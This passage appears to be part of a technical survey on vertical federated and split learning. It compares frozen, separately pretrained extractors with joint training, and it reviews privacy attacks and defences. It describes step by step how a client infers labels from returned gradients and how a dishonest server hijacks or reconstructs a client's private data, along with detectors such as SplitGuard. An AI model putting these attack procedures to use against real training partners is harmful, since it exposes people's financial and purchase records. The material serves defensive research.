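In *Mixture of Predefined Experts*, Irureta, Azkune and colleagues (2026) avoid training the extractors. Each client uses a publicly available encoder already trained on a large general dataset and keeps its weights fixed. For images, they used DINOv2. For tables, they wrote out each row as text, with every column's name and value, and fed it to Qwen3-Embedding, which turns text into embeddings. Each client sends its embeddings once.

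Their system, Split-MoPE, also handles customers whom some clients don't know. The server has several small classifiers, called experts, one for every combination of clients that includes the label holder. With the bank, the retailer and the insurer, there are four: the bank alone, the bank with either partner, and all three together. A further small network, the router, gives expert i a weight g_i between 0 and 1. The prediction is

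ŷ = Σ_i g_i E_i(z_i) / Σ_i g_i,

where z_i contains the embeddings that expert E_i uses. The server fills in padding for missing embeddings. It trains the experts and the router together, so the router learns which combinations to rely on. Each additional client doubles the number of experts, and a bank with ten partners would need 1,024.

For 25,000 customers, embeddings of 384 numbers and 100 epochs, Irureta and colleagues calculate that joint training transfers 7.68 GB, while a single upload transfers 38.4 MB. The difference is 200-fold because joint training sends data in both directions in each of the 100 epochs. The saving comes from freezing the encoders, so an ordinary joint classifier on the same embeddings would save as much.

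That ordinary classifier was also about as accurate as Split-MoPE when no data were missing. On CIFAR-10, with each image split between two clients, it reached 95.61% and Split-MoPE 95.63%, while the label holder alone reached 91.25%. When the second client lacked 70% of the samples, the ordinary classifier reached 90.80% and Split-MoPE 91.98%. The gap was wider on a table of breast cancer measurements. With 70% missing, Split-MoPE had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 87.7, compared with 82.9 for the ordinary classifier and 86.4 for the label holder alone.

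On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 81.5% with frozen encoders to 47.6% when the encoders were trained jointly. Such a large drop suggests that this particular training damaged what the encoders had already learned, so it is weak evidence against joint training in general. Accuracy also depends on the choice of encoder, and a larger version of DINOv2 raised Split-MoPE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.6% to 98.5%.

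Irureta and colleagues tested robustness by adding clients that sent random numbers instead of embeddings. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each system lost when no samples were missing.

| Noisy clients | Split-MoPE, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-10 | Split-MoPE, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 3.05 | 3.15 | 8.34 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 5.28 | 4.98 | 15.43 |
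| 5 | 3.53 | 5.92 | 20.38 | 18.81 |

With one noisy client on CIFAR-10, the router gave all the weight to the two experts, out of four, that didn't use that client's embeddings. The protection weakened as more noisy clients joined. With five noisy clients on CIFAR-100, Split-MoPE lost more accuracy than the ordinary classifier.

Random noise is a mild test of malicious behaviour because it has no connection with the labels, so the router can learn to ignore it. A client that sends useful embeddings and adds a backdoor trigger to 1% of them would probably get a high weight. The noisy clients were also extra participants, so the honest ones still supplied all the useful information. If the insurer turned malicious, the bank would lose the insurer's information even if the router ignored every false embedding.

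With fixed embeddings, the server may not need repeated training for its joint model either. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a method, also called *VAFL* but unrelated to the asynchronous one, that calculates a linear prediction layer directly. The layer's weights are W = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the embeddings, Y holds the labels and γ limits the size of the weights. Most of their work is about calculating W while the parties keep their embeddings private. A server that already holds all the embeddings can apply the formula itself, but it should purify them first because every client's embeddings affect W.

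### Cheaper exchanges with label feedback

Other methods still use the labels to guide the extractors but need fewer exchanges. In *Improving Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning by Efficient Communication with ADMM*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2022) let each client take several training steps after every message. Their method uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which divides an optimisation problem into parts that different machines can solve in turn.

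The server has a linear head W_i for each client and adds up their outputs to make a prediction. For every customer, it also chooses a target z that fits the label but stays close to the current prediction. It then sends client i the residual

s_i = z − Σ_{k≠i} h_k W_k,

which is the part of the target that the other clients' outputs don't account for. The client also receives W_i and a correction term, and adjusts its extractor for several steps to bring h_i W_i closer to s_i.

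With separate pretraining, reaching 65% accuracy on CIFAR with nine clients took 125 MB of communication, compared with 4,082 MB for ordinary joint training. The saving was smaller on NUS-WIDE, where traffic fell from 199 MB to 67 MB. A simpler method, FedBCD, applies the same returned gradient several times. It needed less traffic than ordinary joint training on CIFAR but almost three times as much on MNIST, so extra local steps don't always reduce communication.

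The ADMM method provides no isolation, because the residual depends on every other client's embedding. In the earlier two-client example, with a target of 1 and both heads fixed at 1, a false embedding of −3 gives the honest client a residual of 4. The honest client then takes several steps towards that residual before the next message arrives. But if the server trains with one client at a time, there are no other embeddings to subtract, and s_i equals z. The method could therefore reduce communication during pretraining without breaking isolation, though nobody seems to have tried this.

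Compression could also be part of pretraining. Using one byte per number instead of four would reduce the frozen plan's traffic from 3.10 GB to 0.78 GB, provided the loss of precision didn't lengthen training. Compressing only the embeddings, as a method called C-VFL does, can at most halve the traffic, because the gradients still come back at full size.

The final table compares the options for 60,000 customers and 128 numbers per embedding. Every option needs labels for the joint model, so the third column covers only the extractors.

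| Option | Traffic per client | Labels needed to train extractors | Isolation of extractors from other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, 100 epochs | 6.14 GB | Yes | None |
| Joint training with ADMM | 3 to 33 times less than ordinary joint training in published tests | Yes | None |
| Pretraining for 50 epochs, then 100 joint epochs | 9.22 GB | Yes | Ends when joint training begins |
| Pretraining for 50 epochs, freezing, one upload | 3.10 GB | Yes | Complete |
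| The same with one-byte numbers | 0.78 GB | Yes | Complete |
| Decoupled training, 20 uploads to each of four aggregators | 2.46 GB | No | Complete |
| Decoupled training, one upload to one aggregator | 0.03 GB | No | Complete |
| Public encoders, one upload | 0.03 GB | No | Complete |

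## What separate training costs in model quality

During pretraining, a client's extractor gets feedback only on what that client's own data can predict. A feature that is useful only in combination with another client's data may be missing from the embedding, and a joint model trained on frozen extractors cannot recover it. Joint training can learn such features, but it can also leave one client's extractor poorly trained because another client's data already predict the labels. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

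### Features that matter only in combination

Suppose the retailer and the insurer each hold one random bit about every customer, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they are equal).

| Retailer's bit, x_1 | Insurer's bit, x_2 | Label, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever bit the retailer sees, half of the customers with that bit have label 1, so the retailer alone can't exceed 50% accuracy. The same is true of the insurer. A joint model that computes x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2 predicts every label correctly.

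The returned gradient doesn't help the retailer either. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient with respect to the temporary head's score is p − y, where y is the label and p is the predicted probability that it is 1. If the head multiplies the embedding by a weight a, the server returns a(p − y). Among customers whose retailer bit is the same, this averages a(p − ½), which pushes p towards ½ and is zero once p gets there. Single batches rarely contain equal numbers of both labels, so some gradient remains, but it is noise.

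With only one bit, the frozen extractor may still be usable. If it computes h_1 = w_1x_1 and w_1 is still 0.3 after pretraining, the bit can be recovered from the embedding, and a joint model with a hidden layer can learn the exclusive-or. But a penalty on the extractor's complexity, such as the one *RVFR* uses, can shrink w_1 towards zero, because the bit does not reduce the loss when the client trains alone. A real retailer may also have to compress 1,000 purchase features into 32 numbers. Pretraining favours features that predict default by themselves, so a feature that is useless alone is kept only by chance.

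Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, tested a continuous version of this problem. They generated pairs of random vectors and gave each of two data sources a scrambled copy of one vector from the pair. The label showed whether the two vectors pointed in broadly similar or opposite directions. Networks trained on either source alone reached 51.4% and 51.8% accuracy, while a network trained on both reached 92%.

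Du and colleagues also built a milder case with three labels. A third of the samples had label 0, which a network could recognise from either source alone, but telling label 1 from label 2 required both sources. Networks trained on one source reached 70.9% and 70.1%, and a network trained jointly on both reached 94.4%. If frozen extractors kept only the features each client could use alone, a joint model built on them would recognise label 0 and guess between labels 1 and 2. Its accuracy would be about 67%, a loss of about 28 points. They did not train a joint model on frozen extractors for these data, so the real loss could be smaller.

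Real data contain such combinations too. From Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action videos, Du and colleagues picked ten classes in which joint training did well. Joint training was 54.7% accurate on these classes, compared with 46.3% for averaging the predictions of separate picture and sound networks, even though predictions from sound alone were right only 1% of the time. Over all 400 classes, however, the joint network was slightly less accurate than the average, at 74.3% against 74.8%.

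### When one client's data explain the labels first

Joint training can do worse than separate training because all clients share one loss. At the start, the model gives a defaulter a default probability of about 0.5, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is −0.5. If the bank's account histories soon raise the probability to 0.98, the gradient shrinks to −0.02. The gradients that the server returns to the retailer and the insurer are multiplied by this same factor, so their extractors almost stop learning from that customer.

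Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that this can happen even when both sources are informative. In their model, each class has a recognisable feature in each source, and the network adds up the outputs of two one-layer extractors. Early in training, the strength Γ with which an extractor responds to its feature grows roughly as

Γ ← Γ + ηAΓ^(q−1), with q at least 3,

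where η is the step size and A is roughly constant. A small head start therefore becomes a large lead. With q = 3 and equal A, suppose the two extractors start at 0.010 and 0.011. By the time the stronger one reaches 1, the weaker one has only reached about 0.1. The loss then starts to fall, and the weaker extractor never catches up.

Let μ_1 and μ_2 be the shares of samples for which each source alone has too little information. A network trained only on source r has a test error of about μ_r, so it learns nearly all the useful information in that source. If p_r is the probability that source r wins the competition for a class, the joint network has an error of about p_1μ_1 + p_2μ_2. With μ_1 = 2%, μ_2 = 6% and p_1 = 0.7, the joint network's error is about 3.2%, compared with about 2% for a network trained only on source 1.

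The result depends on a simplified data model in which no feature requires both sources, so the theory leaves out the main benefit of joint training. It explains why separate training can outperform joint training but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Comparisons on video, sound and text

Most of the measurements come from multimodal learning, which combines sources such as sound and video. Many multimodal networks are structured like a vertical system, with one extractor per source and a joint model that takes the concatenated embeddings.

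Du and colleagues compared three ways of combining two sources, and the table gives the test accuracy of each. VGG-Sound contains videos sorted by the sound in them. UCF101 contains human actions, shown as still frames and as motion between frames. ModelNet40 contains objects seen from the front and the back. Its joint result comes from an earlier paper, whose network mixes the sources in its middle layers.

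| Dataset | Joint training | Joint linear classifier on frozen extractors | Average of separate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound | 49.5% | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Kinetics-400 | 74.3% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| UCF101 | 82.3% | 84.4% | 86.8% |
| ModelNet40 | 90.1% | 91.7% | 91.9% |

Models with frozen, separately trained extractors beat ordinary jointly trained models on all four datasets, by 1.5 to 2.1 points. To find out why, Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each extractor's output. On UCF101, the motion extractor scored 75.0% after separate training and 48.1% after joint training. On VGG-Sound, joint training lowered the picture extractor's score from 23.2% to 15.6% and the sound extractor's by less than two points.

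Further joint training of the pretrained extractors added almost nothing to accuracy on VGG-Sound. Accuracy was 50.95% with frozen extractors and between 49.37% and 50.98% with fine-tuning at four learning rates. It reached 53.5% with a method that trains a new network jointly but penalises each extractor when its output differs from that of its separately trained counterpart.

Freezing the extractors doesn't guarantee that the joint model uses them well. On UCF101, Du and colleagues split the joint linear classifier in half and tested each half alone. The motion half reached only 52.9%, compared with 75.0% for the separate motion network. The sources were again competing in the one layer they still shared, which explains why simple averaging did better on this dataset.

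The largest recent gap between joint and separate training is on CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express emotions. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, compared networks with nearly equal numbers of weights. Joint training reached 56.7%, and the best of six methods for balancing sound and video reached 65.0%. Training one sound network and one video network separately and adding their scores gave 71.1%.

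Better joint training may close much of that gap. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (Vo, Fayek and Nguyen, 2026) attaches a probe to each extractor during training and uses the probes' accuracy to set how much to enlarge the weaker extractor's gradients, up to a factor of two. Together with an older method that reduces the stronger source's gradients, this gave 71.5% on CREMA-D, 9.9 points more than ordinary joint training. The 71.5% is not directly comparable with the 71.1%, because the two studies' baselines differ by about five points. In a vertical system, the enlargement would depend on every client's probe, so a dishonest client could change how fast the others train.

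Joint training sometimes performs better than separate training. On a two-class version of CMU-MOSEI, which asks whether a speaker's opinion is positive or negative, Burenko and Vetrov measured 77.2% for three separate networks and 80.0% for jointly trained ones. Joint training also did better on Hateful Memes, where a correct answer requires both the picture and the caption. However, it scored 72.4%, only 1.1 points above the text network alone, and Burenko and Vetrov are not sure that it learned from both sources.

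Large models that answer questions about images or search across text and pictures tend to do better with joint training. In *FuseLIP* (2025), models with frozen image and text extractors did worse on most tasks than models trained from scratch. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that training the image extractor instead of freezing it greatly improved the embeddings, but notes mixed results for related models. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) warns against judging extractors by their solo results. Longer pretraining made the image extractor more accurate by itself, but after identical joint training, the extractor with the shortest pretraining led to the best answers to questions about images.

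These results may apply only partly to a bank and its partners. The network structure is similar, and competition can arise wherever clients share a loss. But sound and video often show the same event, whereas a retailer and an insurer record different parts of a person's life, so combinations of their data may matter more. Company data are also mostly tables, for which small networks often suffice, and none of these comparisons used tables. The closest evidence comes from Split-MoPE. On a table of breast cancer measurements, Irureta and colleagues found that adding a second client's frozen embeddings to an ordinary classifier raised the F1 score from 86.4 to 93.4, but those embeddings came from extractors trained on public data.

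*RVFR* lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy with two clients and 2.9 with four. Part of the larger loss might arise because dividing the same features among more clients splits more feature combinations between clients. The later stages of the defence could also explain it.

### Weak clients and few labels

A client with weak data can harm the others in joint training without being dishonest. Burenko and Vetrov simulated this with CIFAR-100 by giving one source 95% of the training images and the other 5%, then pairing images of the same class. The network was trained repeatedly on the weak source's few images and could fit them quickly. Joint training reached 34.0% accuracy, while two networks trained on the strong source alone reached 78.5%.

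Separate training confines the overfitting to the weak client's extractor, but the final prediction can still be less accurate. Replacing one of the two strong networks with a weak one lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 74.1%. With four networks in total, including the weak source gave the best results, because the strong networks' scores then had more weight.

Overfitting is a particular danger when the server has few labels. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 yes-or-no purchase features unrelated to default, each as likely to be yes as no. With 20 labelled customers, about 21 of these features will match the labels of at least 15 customers, or three quarters, by chance. With 200 labelled customers, practically none will match at least three quarters of the labels. An extractor can easily fit such coincidences during pretraining, and the temporary head has no better data from another client to correct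 it.

The damage can spread to the joint model if the server trains it on the customers used in pretraining. An extractor that has memorised their labels produces embeddings that look almost perfectly informative, so the joint model relies on them too heavily and fails on new applicants. The server can prevent this by leaving some labelled customers out of pretraining and training the joint model on them.

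It can also stop pretraining early or give a weak client a smaller extractor. Or it can have the client first train an autoencoder on all its records, including unlabeled ones, as Amalanshu and colleagues do. None of these measures requires data from another client, so the clients remain isolated.

### Measuring the loss and choosing a method

A bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose by comparing separate and joint training on data it trusts, such as the simulated partnership it uses for testing attacks. All clients in the comparison have to be honest, because an attack could lower the accuracy of joint training and make separate training look better than it is.

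1. Divide the labelled customers into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Pretrain each client's extractor alone and measure how well its temporary head predicts the labels in the test set.
3. Average these separate predictions. Then train a joint model on the frozen embeddings, once with a linear layer and once with a hidden layer.
4. Train the whole network jointly from scratch, and again starting from the pretrained extractors.
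5. Train a probe on each extractor from the joint network and compare it with a probe on the pretrained one.

The bank should repeat all this with several random seeds. If only 3% of its borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is 97% accurate, so the bank should not rely on accuracy. The cross-entropy loss on the test set, or the share of defaulters among the 5% of applicants with the highest scores, is more informative.

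Du and colleagues use part of this comparison as a quick test. If a linear classifier on frozen extractors beats the average of the separate predictions, they conclude that combining features from different sources helps. The test can mislead if the classifier makes little use of one source, as on UCF101. A linear layer also cannot represent an exclusive-or, but the version with a hidden layer can.

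| Result | Likely reason | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractors do as well as joint training, or better | Few combinations are missing, or competition harms joint training | Freeze |
| Joint training is better, although its extractors are no better in the probes | The frozen embeddings lack features that matter in combination | Improve the embeddings, then consider limited fine-tuning |
| Joint training is still much better after these changes | The task depends heavily on combinations | Train jointly, if the clients are trustworthy enough |
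| No method clearly beats the best single client | The partners add little | Reconsider the partnership |

Embeddings can often be improved without giving up isolation. The server can allow longer embeddings, which increases communication proportionally. The client can also add a reconstruction term to its loss, so that the extractor has to preserve information that doesn't predict the label on its own.

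If the bank does fine-tune, it should limit how far each extractor can move in total, not just in each step. In the earlier two-client example, a false embedding of −3 pulled w_1 from its pretrained value of 1 towards 4. If client 1 keeps w_1 within 0.1 of its pretrained value, w_1 stops at 1.1.

Penalizing departures from the pretrained output, as the method that reached 53.5% on VGG-Sound does, is less safe. With a penalty of 50(w_1 − 1)², client 2's false −3 moves w_1 only to 1.03, but if client 2 sends −300, w_1 moves to 3.97.

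The choice also depends on how likely an attack is. In the invented example from the discussion of testing, separate pretraining lowered accuracy by three points without an attack and raised it by 20 with one. Separate pretraining therefore improves average accuracy if the probability of an attack is above 13%. A bank that fears large losses from approving bad loans would accept separate pretraining at a lower probability.

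### Redundant clients and complementary clients

Purification works only if the clients' data overlap enough for embeddings from honest clients to expose a false one, but collaboration helps most when each client has information the others lack.

Suppose the bank's model is 80% accurate alone, 85% with the retailer, and 88% with both the retailer and the insurer. If the insurer turns dishonest and sends embeddings with no useful information, the server can do no better than ignore them and return to 85%, even if it detects the problem. Purification, like any defence, cannot preserve the three points the insurer added and can at best keep accuracy from falling below 85%.

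The exclusive-or is the worst case. If the insurer reverses its bit for every applicant, each combination that reaches the server still looks normal, but accuracy falls from 100% to zero, compared with 50% if the insurer were ignored. At the other extreme, two clients with identical data expose each other's errors but don't improve each other's predictions.

With several clients of each kind, insurers could check each other, as could retailers, and the two groups would still contribute different information. But if one client may be dishonest, the recovery condition requires any difference between customers to appear in the data of at least three clients, and few banks will find three insurers that cover the same people.

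A precaution that sacrifices less model quality is to limit each partner's influence on the decision. The bank could use the temporary heads' scores, expressed as log-odds, and let the insurer add or subtract at most 0.5. By sending −0.5 instead of an honest +0.5, the insurer could cut an applicant's estimated probability of default from 20% to about 8%, but no further. However, added scores cannot represent combinations such as exclusive-or, where the insurer's bit reverses the meaning of the retailer's.

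## What the exchanged gradients reveal

Pretraining each client alone stops clients from changing one another's extractors, but each client still exchanges embeddings and gradients with the server throughout its session. The retailer may be able to use the gradients it receives to work out the bank's labels, which show who failed to repay a loan. A dishonest bank could use the exchange to reconstruct what the retailer's customers bought. Keeping the other clients away doesn't reduce either risk, because each involves only one client and the server.

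### How a gradient gives away a label

As in the exclusive-or example, the gradient with respect to the head's score is p − y. Since the predicted probability p lies between 0 and 1, the gradient is negative for every defaulter (y = 1) and positive for every other customer (y = 0).

The retailer receives the gradient for its embedding. If the head is a single linear layer with weights a, that gradient is

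g = (p − y)a.

Suppose a = (2, −1) and p = 0.3 for two customers. The gradient is (−1.4, 0.7) for the one who defaulted and (0.6, −0.3) for the one who didn't, so they point in exactly opposite directions. If the retailer learns from any source that one customer defaulted, it can label the rest of the batch by direction without knowing a. With a deeper head, a differs between customers and the pattern is less exact. According to the analysis of two-class tasks in *HASSLE* (2025), gradients still point in broadly the same direction when the labels match and broadly opposite directions when they differ, provided the weights change little within an epoch.

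The length of the gradient can reveal the label too. If 3% of borrowers default and the head predicts 0.03 for everyone, a defaulter's gradient is about 32 times (0.97/0.03) as long as a non-defaulter's. In *ExPLoit*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2023) tried a length-based attack on Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks, of which about 10% led to a purchase. It was about as accurate as their own, more elaborate attack, which identified over 99% of the labels. However, they chose the cut-off between long and short gradients using the true labels, which a real attacker couldn't do. Guessing "no purchase" every time would also be right about 90% of the time.

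### Recovering labels by matching gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi's attack also works with many classes. In their setting, one party has the features and the other has the labels, as in a pretraining session. The attacker follows the procedure honestly and doesn't know the server's network, but it knows the number of classes and roughly how common each one is.

1. During training, it saves every embedding it sends and the gradient it gets back.
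2. It creates its own substitute for the server's head and an adjustable guess at each sample's label.
3. It computes the gradients that this head and these labels would have produced.
4. It adjusts both until the computed gradients match the saved ones. Two further terms in its loss favour labels that occur in the known proportions and agree with the substitute head's predictions.
5. It repeats this with up to 500 combinations of settings and keeps the one with the closest match.

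The result groups the samples by label. If some classes are rarer than others, the attacker can tell which label each group has from its size. Otherwise the attacker needs one known example per class.

After ten epochs of training with a two-layer head on the server, the gradient-matching attack recovered 99.53% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and 94.38% in CIFAR-100. An older attack, which fits a classifier to four labelled embeddings per class, recovered only 15.3% in CIFAR-100. It needs embeddings that separate the classes well, whereas gradient matching uses gradients that the server computes from the labels. Stopping after one epoch would have reduced the leak in CIFAR-100 to 30.65%, because the server's head changes quickly at first and a fixed substitute approximates it poorly.

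### Whether a temporary head makes this easier

No study in this area seems to compare a single-client head with a joint model while keeping everything else the same, so we have to rely on reasoning and indirect evidence. There are several reasons to expect more leakage.

During pretraining, the client supplies the head's entire input and so knows all of it. In joint training, the gradients also depend on the other clients' embeddings, which the attacker would have to guess before it could reproduce the server's calculation. The head is also likely to be small, since the server will discard it. When Kariyappa and Qureshi moved several layers from the client to the server, their attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 94.38% to 65.74%. They attribute the drop partly to the server's network being larger and partly to its being less like the attacker's substitute.

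Pretraining also makes each extractor predict the labels as well as it can by itself, which helps attackers who use embeddings instead of gradients. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that embeddings contained more information about the labels when there were fewer feature-holding clients. However, having fewer clients in those experiments also gave each one a larger share of the features, whereas the retailer has the same features whether it trains alone or with the others.

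The same researchers argue that many attacks are weaker than they look, but their evidence is less reassuring for a bank. One attack, which used a few labelled embeddings, scored 93.9% on the ten digits of MNIST but only 18.7% at telling odd digits from even ones. They had rescaled the second score so that random guessing counted as 10% instead of 50%, which makes 20% a perfect score. Without the rescaling, the accuracy is about 93%, almost the same as on the ten digits. They also found that sorting gradients into groups worked very badly, even on MNIST with one feature-holding client. Attacks that use the sign of the gradient remained effective. Liu, Xu and colleagues consider these impractical mainly because they are generally restricted to two classes, but loan default has only two classes.

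### Protecting the labels

The server can limit the length of each returned gradient and add random noise. On FashionMNIST, Kariyappa and Qureshi reduced the accuracy of label recovery by 51.8% this way, while test accuracy fell by 2.26%. On CIFAR-10, label recovery fell by 79%, but test accuracy fell by 38%, probably because the extractor learned little from such noisy gradients.

Noise works less well against an attacker that needs only a rough match to the real gradients. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a client that sorts its samples into clusters and tries different assignments of labels to them. It trains a simulated model on each assignment for one round and keeps the one whose gradients are closest in direction to the real ones. With two classes, there are only two assignments to try. Noise and gradient compression did little to stop this attack. But the attack depends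 on how well the clusters match the classes, and a retailer's customer clusters may have little to do with who repays loans.

Another option is to move layers from the client to the server. When Liu, Xu and colleagues moved three layers, the accuracy of a clustering attack on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fell from 73.0% to 20.5%. The accuracy of an attack that used some labelled data fell only from 83.9% to 64.5%. The model's own accuracy hardly changed. In pretraining, however, the extra layers would belong to the temporary head, so the server would have to train them again in the joint model. The client's embeddings would also be closer to its raw data, which would make that data easier for the server to reconstruct.

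The server can instead flip some labels at random before pretraining starts. With randomised response, a standard technique from differential privacy, the server keeps each two-class label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. With ε = 1, it flips about 27% of labels. If 3% of customers default, only about 8% of those whose gradients indicate a default actually defaulted. The server must flip the labels once and reuse them in every epoch, otherwise the client could average out the noise.

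With frozen extractors, the joint model can still use the true labels, because the server no longer returns gradients at that stage. But the extractors would have to learn from "defaults" that are 92% false, and the *RVFR* experiments don't measure how much that would reduce accuracy. Decoupled training avoids returned gradients altogether, usually with some loss of accuracy.

### A server that steers the extractor

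So far we have assumed that the server is honest, as *RVFR* does. But in split learning the client applies whatever gradient it receives, so a dishonest server can train the client's extractor for its own purposes. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) showed this in *Unleashing the Tiger* and called the method feature-space hijacking.

The server needs a public dataset similar to the client's private data, such as another shop's purchase records. It doesn't need any of the client's own records or to know the structure of the client's extractor.

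1. The server trains an encoder and a decoder on the public data, so that the decoder can reconstruct a record from the encoder's output.
2. It trains a third network, D, to distinguish the encoder's outputs from the client's embeddings. D gives a high value to anything that looks like an encoder output.
3. In place of the gradient of the prediction loss, it returns the gradient of log(1 − D(h)), where h is the client's embedding. Following this gradient makes the client's embeddings look more like encoder outputs.
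4. Once the two are similar enough, the server runs the decoder on the client's embeddings and obtains approximate copies of the private records.

In federated averaging, a client could notice a problem by measuring the accuracy of the model it receives. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) points out that this check fails in split learning, because the server can train an honest model on the side and present that one. Good predictions don't prove that the server is honest either, because embeddings from which the bank can reconstruct purchases also contain what it needs to predict defaults.

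In one-to-one pretraining, the retailer has no other client whose gradients it can usefully compare with its own. The insurer trains with a different head on different features, so its gradients should look different even if the bank is honest. The bank can also hijack the retailer's session while treating the insurer correctly, and it discards the head afterwards. Joint vertical training isn't much safer, since the server could send one client false gradients there too.

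### Detecting a hijack with SplitGuard

The gradient of log(1 − D(h)) doesn't depend on the labels, and *SplitGuard* uses this to expose the attack. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. If the server is honest, the gradients from these fake batches should be longer than those from regular batches and point in a different direction. If it is hijacking the extractor, there should be no consistent difference.

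Let F be the gradients from fake batches and R those from regular batches, which the client splits at random into R_1 and R_2. Let θ be the angle between the sums of two sets of gradients and d the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

S = [θ(F, R)d(F, R) − θ(R_1, R_2)d(R_1, R_2)] / [d(F, R) + d(R_1, R_2)],

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It then converts S to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−7S)). A score near 1 suggests an honest server. The client doesn't update its extractor with gradients from fake batches.

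Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek made about 10% of batches fake and ran the first epoch 100 times with each kind of server. The fast rule in the table raises an alarm if a score falls below 0.9 after a fixed early batch. The voting rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are below 0.9. Both rules detected the attack every time.

| Dataset | Fast rule: false alarms | Fast rule: share of epoch before detection | Voting rule: false alarms | Voting rule: share of epoch before detection |
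|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

Waiting longer reduces false alarms but gives the server more time to reconstruct images. Under the fast rule, the server obtained little more than random noise before it was detected. Under the voting rule, it reconstructed the simpler images more accurately, but its CIFAR reconstructions still lacked the images' distinguishing features. The fake batches did not consistently reduce the model's accuracy, but they lengthened an epoch on CIFAR-10 by 22%, from 19.73 to 24.16 seconds.

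*SplitGuard* requires the client to control the labels, which the retailer doesn't. The retailer could get a similar effect by shuffling its embeddings within a batch, so that each arrives under another customer's identifier. This is untested, and when only 3% of customers default, shuffling would change the label attached to an embedding about 6% of the time. An honest bank might also mistake the shuffling for an embedding-swapping attack.

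The later *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard outlier detector, which needs less tuning and raises almost no false alarms on existing attacks. But in *URVFL* (2024), a malicious server in vertical federated learning includes label information in its false gradients and evades the best detectors then available. Perturbing the embeddings or the model stops that attack but seriously damages the honest task. Adding noise to the received gradients only delays feature-space hijacking. The server can't steer a client that trains its extractor without the server's gradients.

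### What a server can reconstruct without cheating

A server can also learn a great deal from the embeddings while returning correct gradients. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called SDAR. The server trains a simulator of the client's extractor on labelled data similar to the client's. The simulator's outputs must work with the server's real head and be hard for a discriminator network to distinguish from the client's embeddings. The server then trains a decoder on these outputs, using a second discriminator to make its results more realistic, and applies the decoder to the client's embeddings. *SplitGuard* can't detect this attack because the gradients are correct.

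On CIFAR-10, with 15 of the network's 20 layers on the client, the reconstructed images had a mean squared error of 0.0212, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15 for pixel values from 0 to 1. With only 5% as much similar data, the mean squared error was 0.0297, and the images were still easy to recognise. With nine layers on the client, the mean squared error fell to 0.0084, so moving layers to the server to protect labels exposes the features.

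This attack may also work better with a single client. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the error rose from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0419 when ten clients with different classes took turns. In per-client pretraining, each head learns from only one client, so the error would probably be closer to the lower figure. All these experiments used images, and tables of purchases may be easier or harder to reconstruct.

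The client can make reconstruction harder by adding a penalty for statistical dependence between its embeddings and its raw data. On CIFAR-100, a strong penalty raised the reconstruction error from 0.0220 to 0.0433 but lowered training accuracy from 96.32% to 74.57%. A weaker penalty raised the error almost as much, to 0.0414, and kept accuracy at 94.31%. Zhu and colleagues reject the defence because the reconstructed images were recognisable even with the strong penalty. Encrypting the embeddings so that the server can compute on them without reading them would prevent reconstruction, but the computation is too slow for deep networks.

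### Pretraining an extractor to resist reconstruction

*ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) also pretrains an extractor before collaborative training, but to protect its inputs from the server. A powerful client or an outside expert trains the extractor on a different task while a simulated attacker tries to reconstruct the inputs, and the loss penalizes the extractor more when the attacker does better. Extra layers also narrow the embedding. The clients then start SplitFed training from this extractor and keep adjusting it at a low learning rate against a weaker simulated attacker. They average their extractors as usual, so a dishonest client can still damage everyone else's.

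In these 2022 results on CIFAR-100, the reconstruction error was 0.050, compared with 0.005 for an unprotected system. Accuracy was 67.5%, about one percentage point lower than the unprotected system's. The strongest simulated attacker needed over three times as much computation as the client's part of the network, which is why an expert does the pretraining. The reconstruction error isn't comparable with the SDAR figures because the networks and attacks differ.

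The retailer could add the same penalty during per-client pretraining without breaking the isolation, since computing it takes only the retailer's own data and embeddings. But the penalty would offer little protection against hijacking. *ResSFL* assumes that the server returns correct gradients, and leaves malicious servers out of its threat model on the grounds that they could neutralise any defence.

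## When clients share weights: defences for split learning and federated averaging

Suppose ten regional banks with different customers but the same kinds of records want to train one model to predict loan defaults. Each bank could pretrain its extractor alone with the server, as the retailer and the insurer do. But in federated averaging, split learning and SplitFed, the clients then share weights, which gives a dishonest bank a direct way to change the others' extractors.

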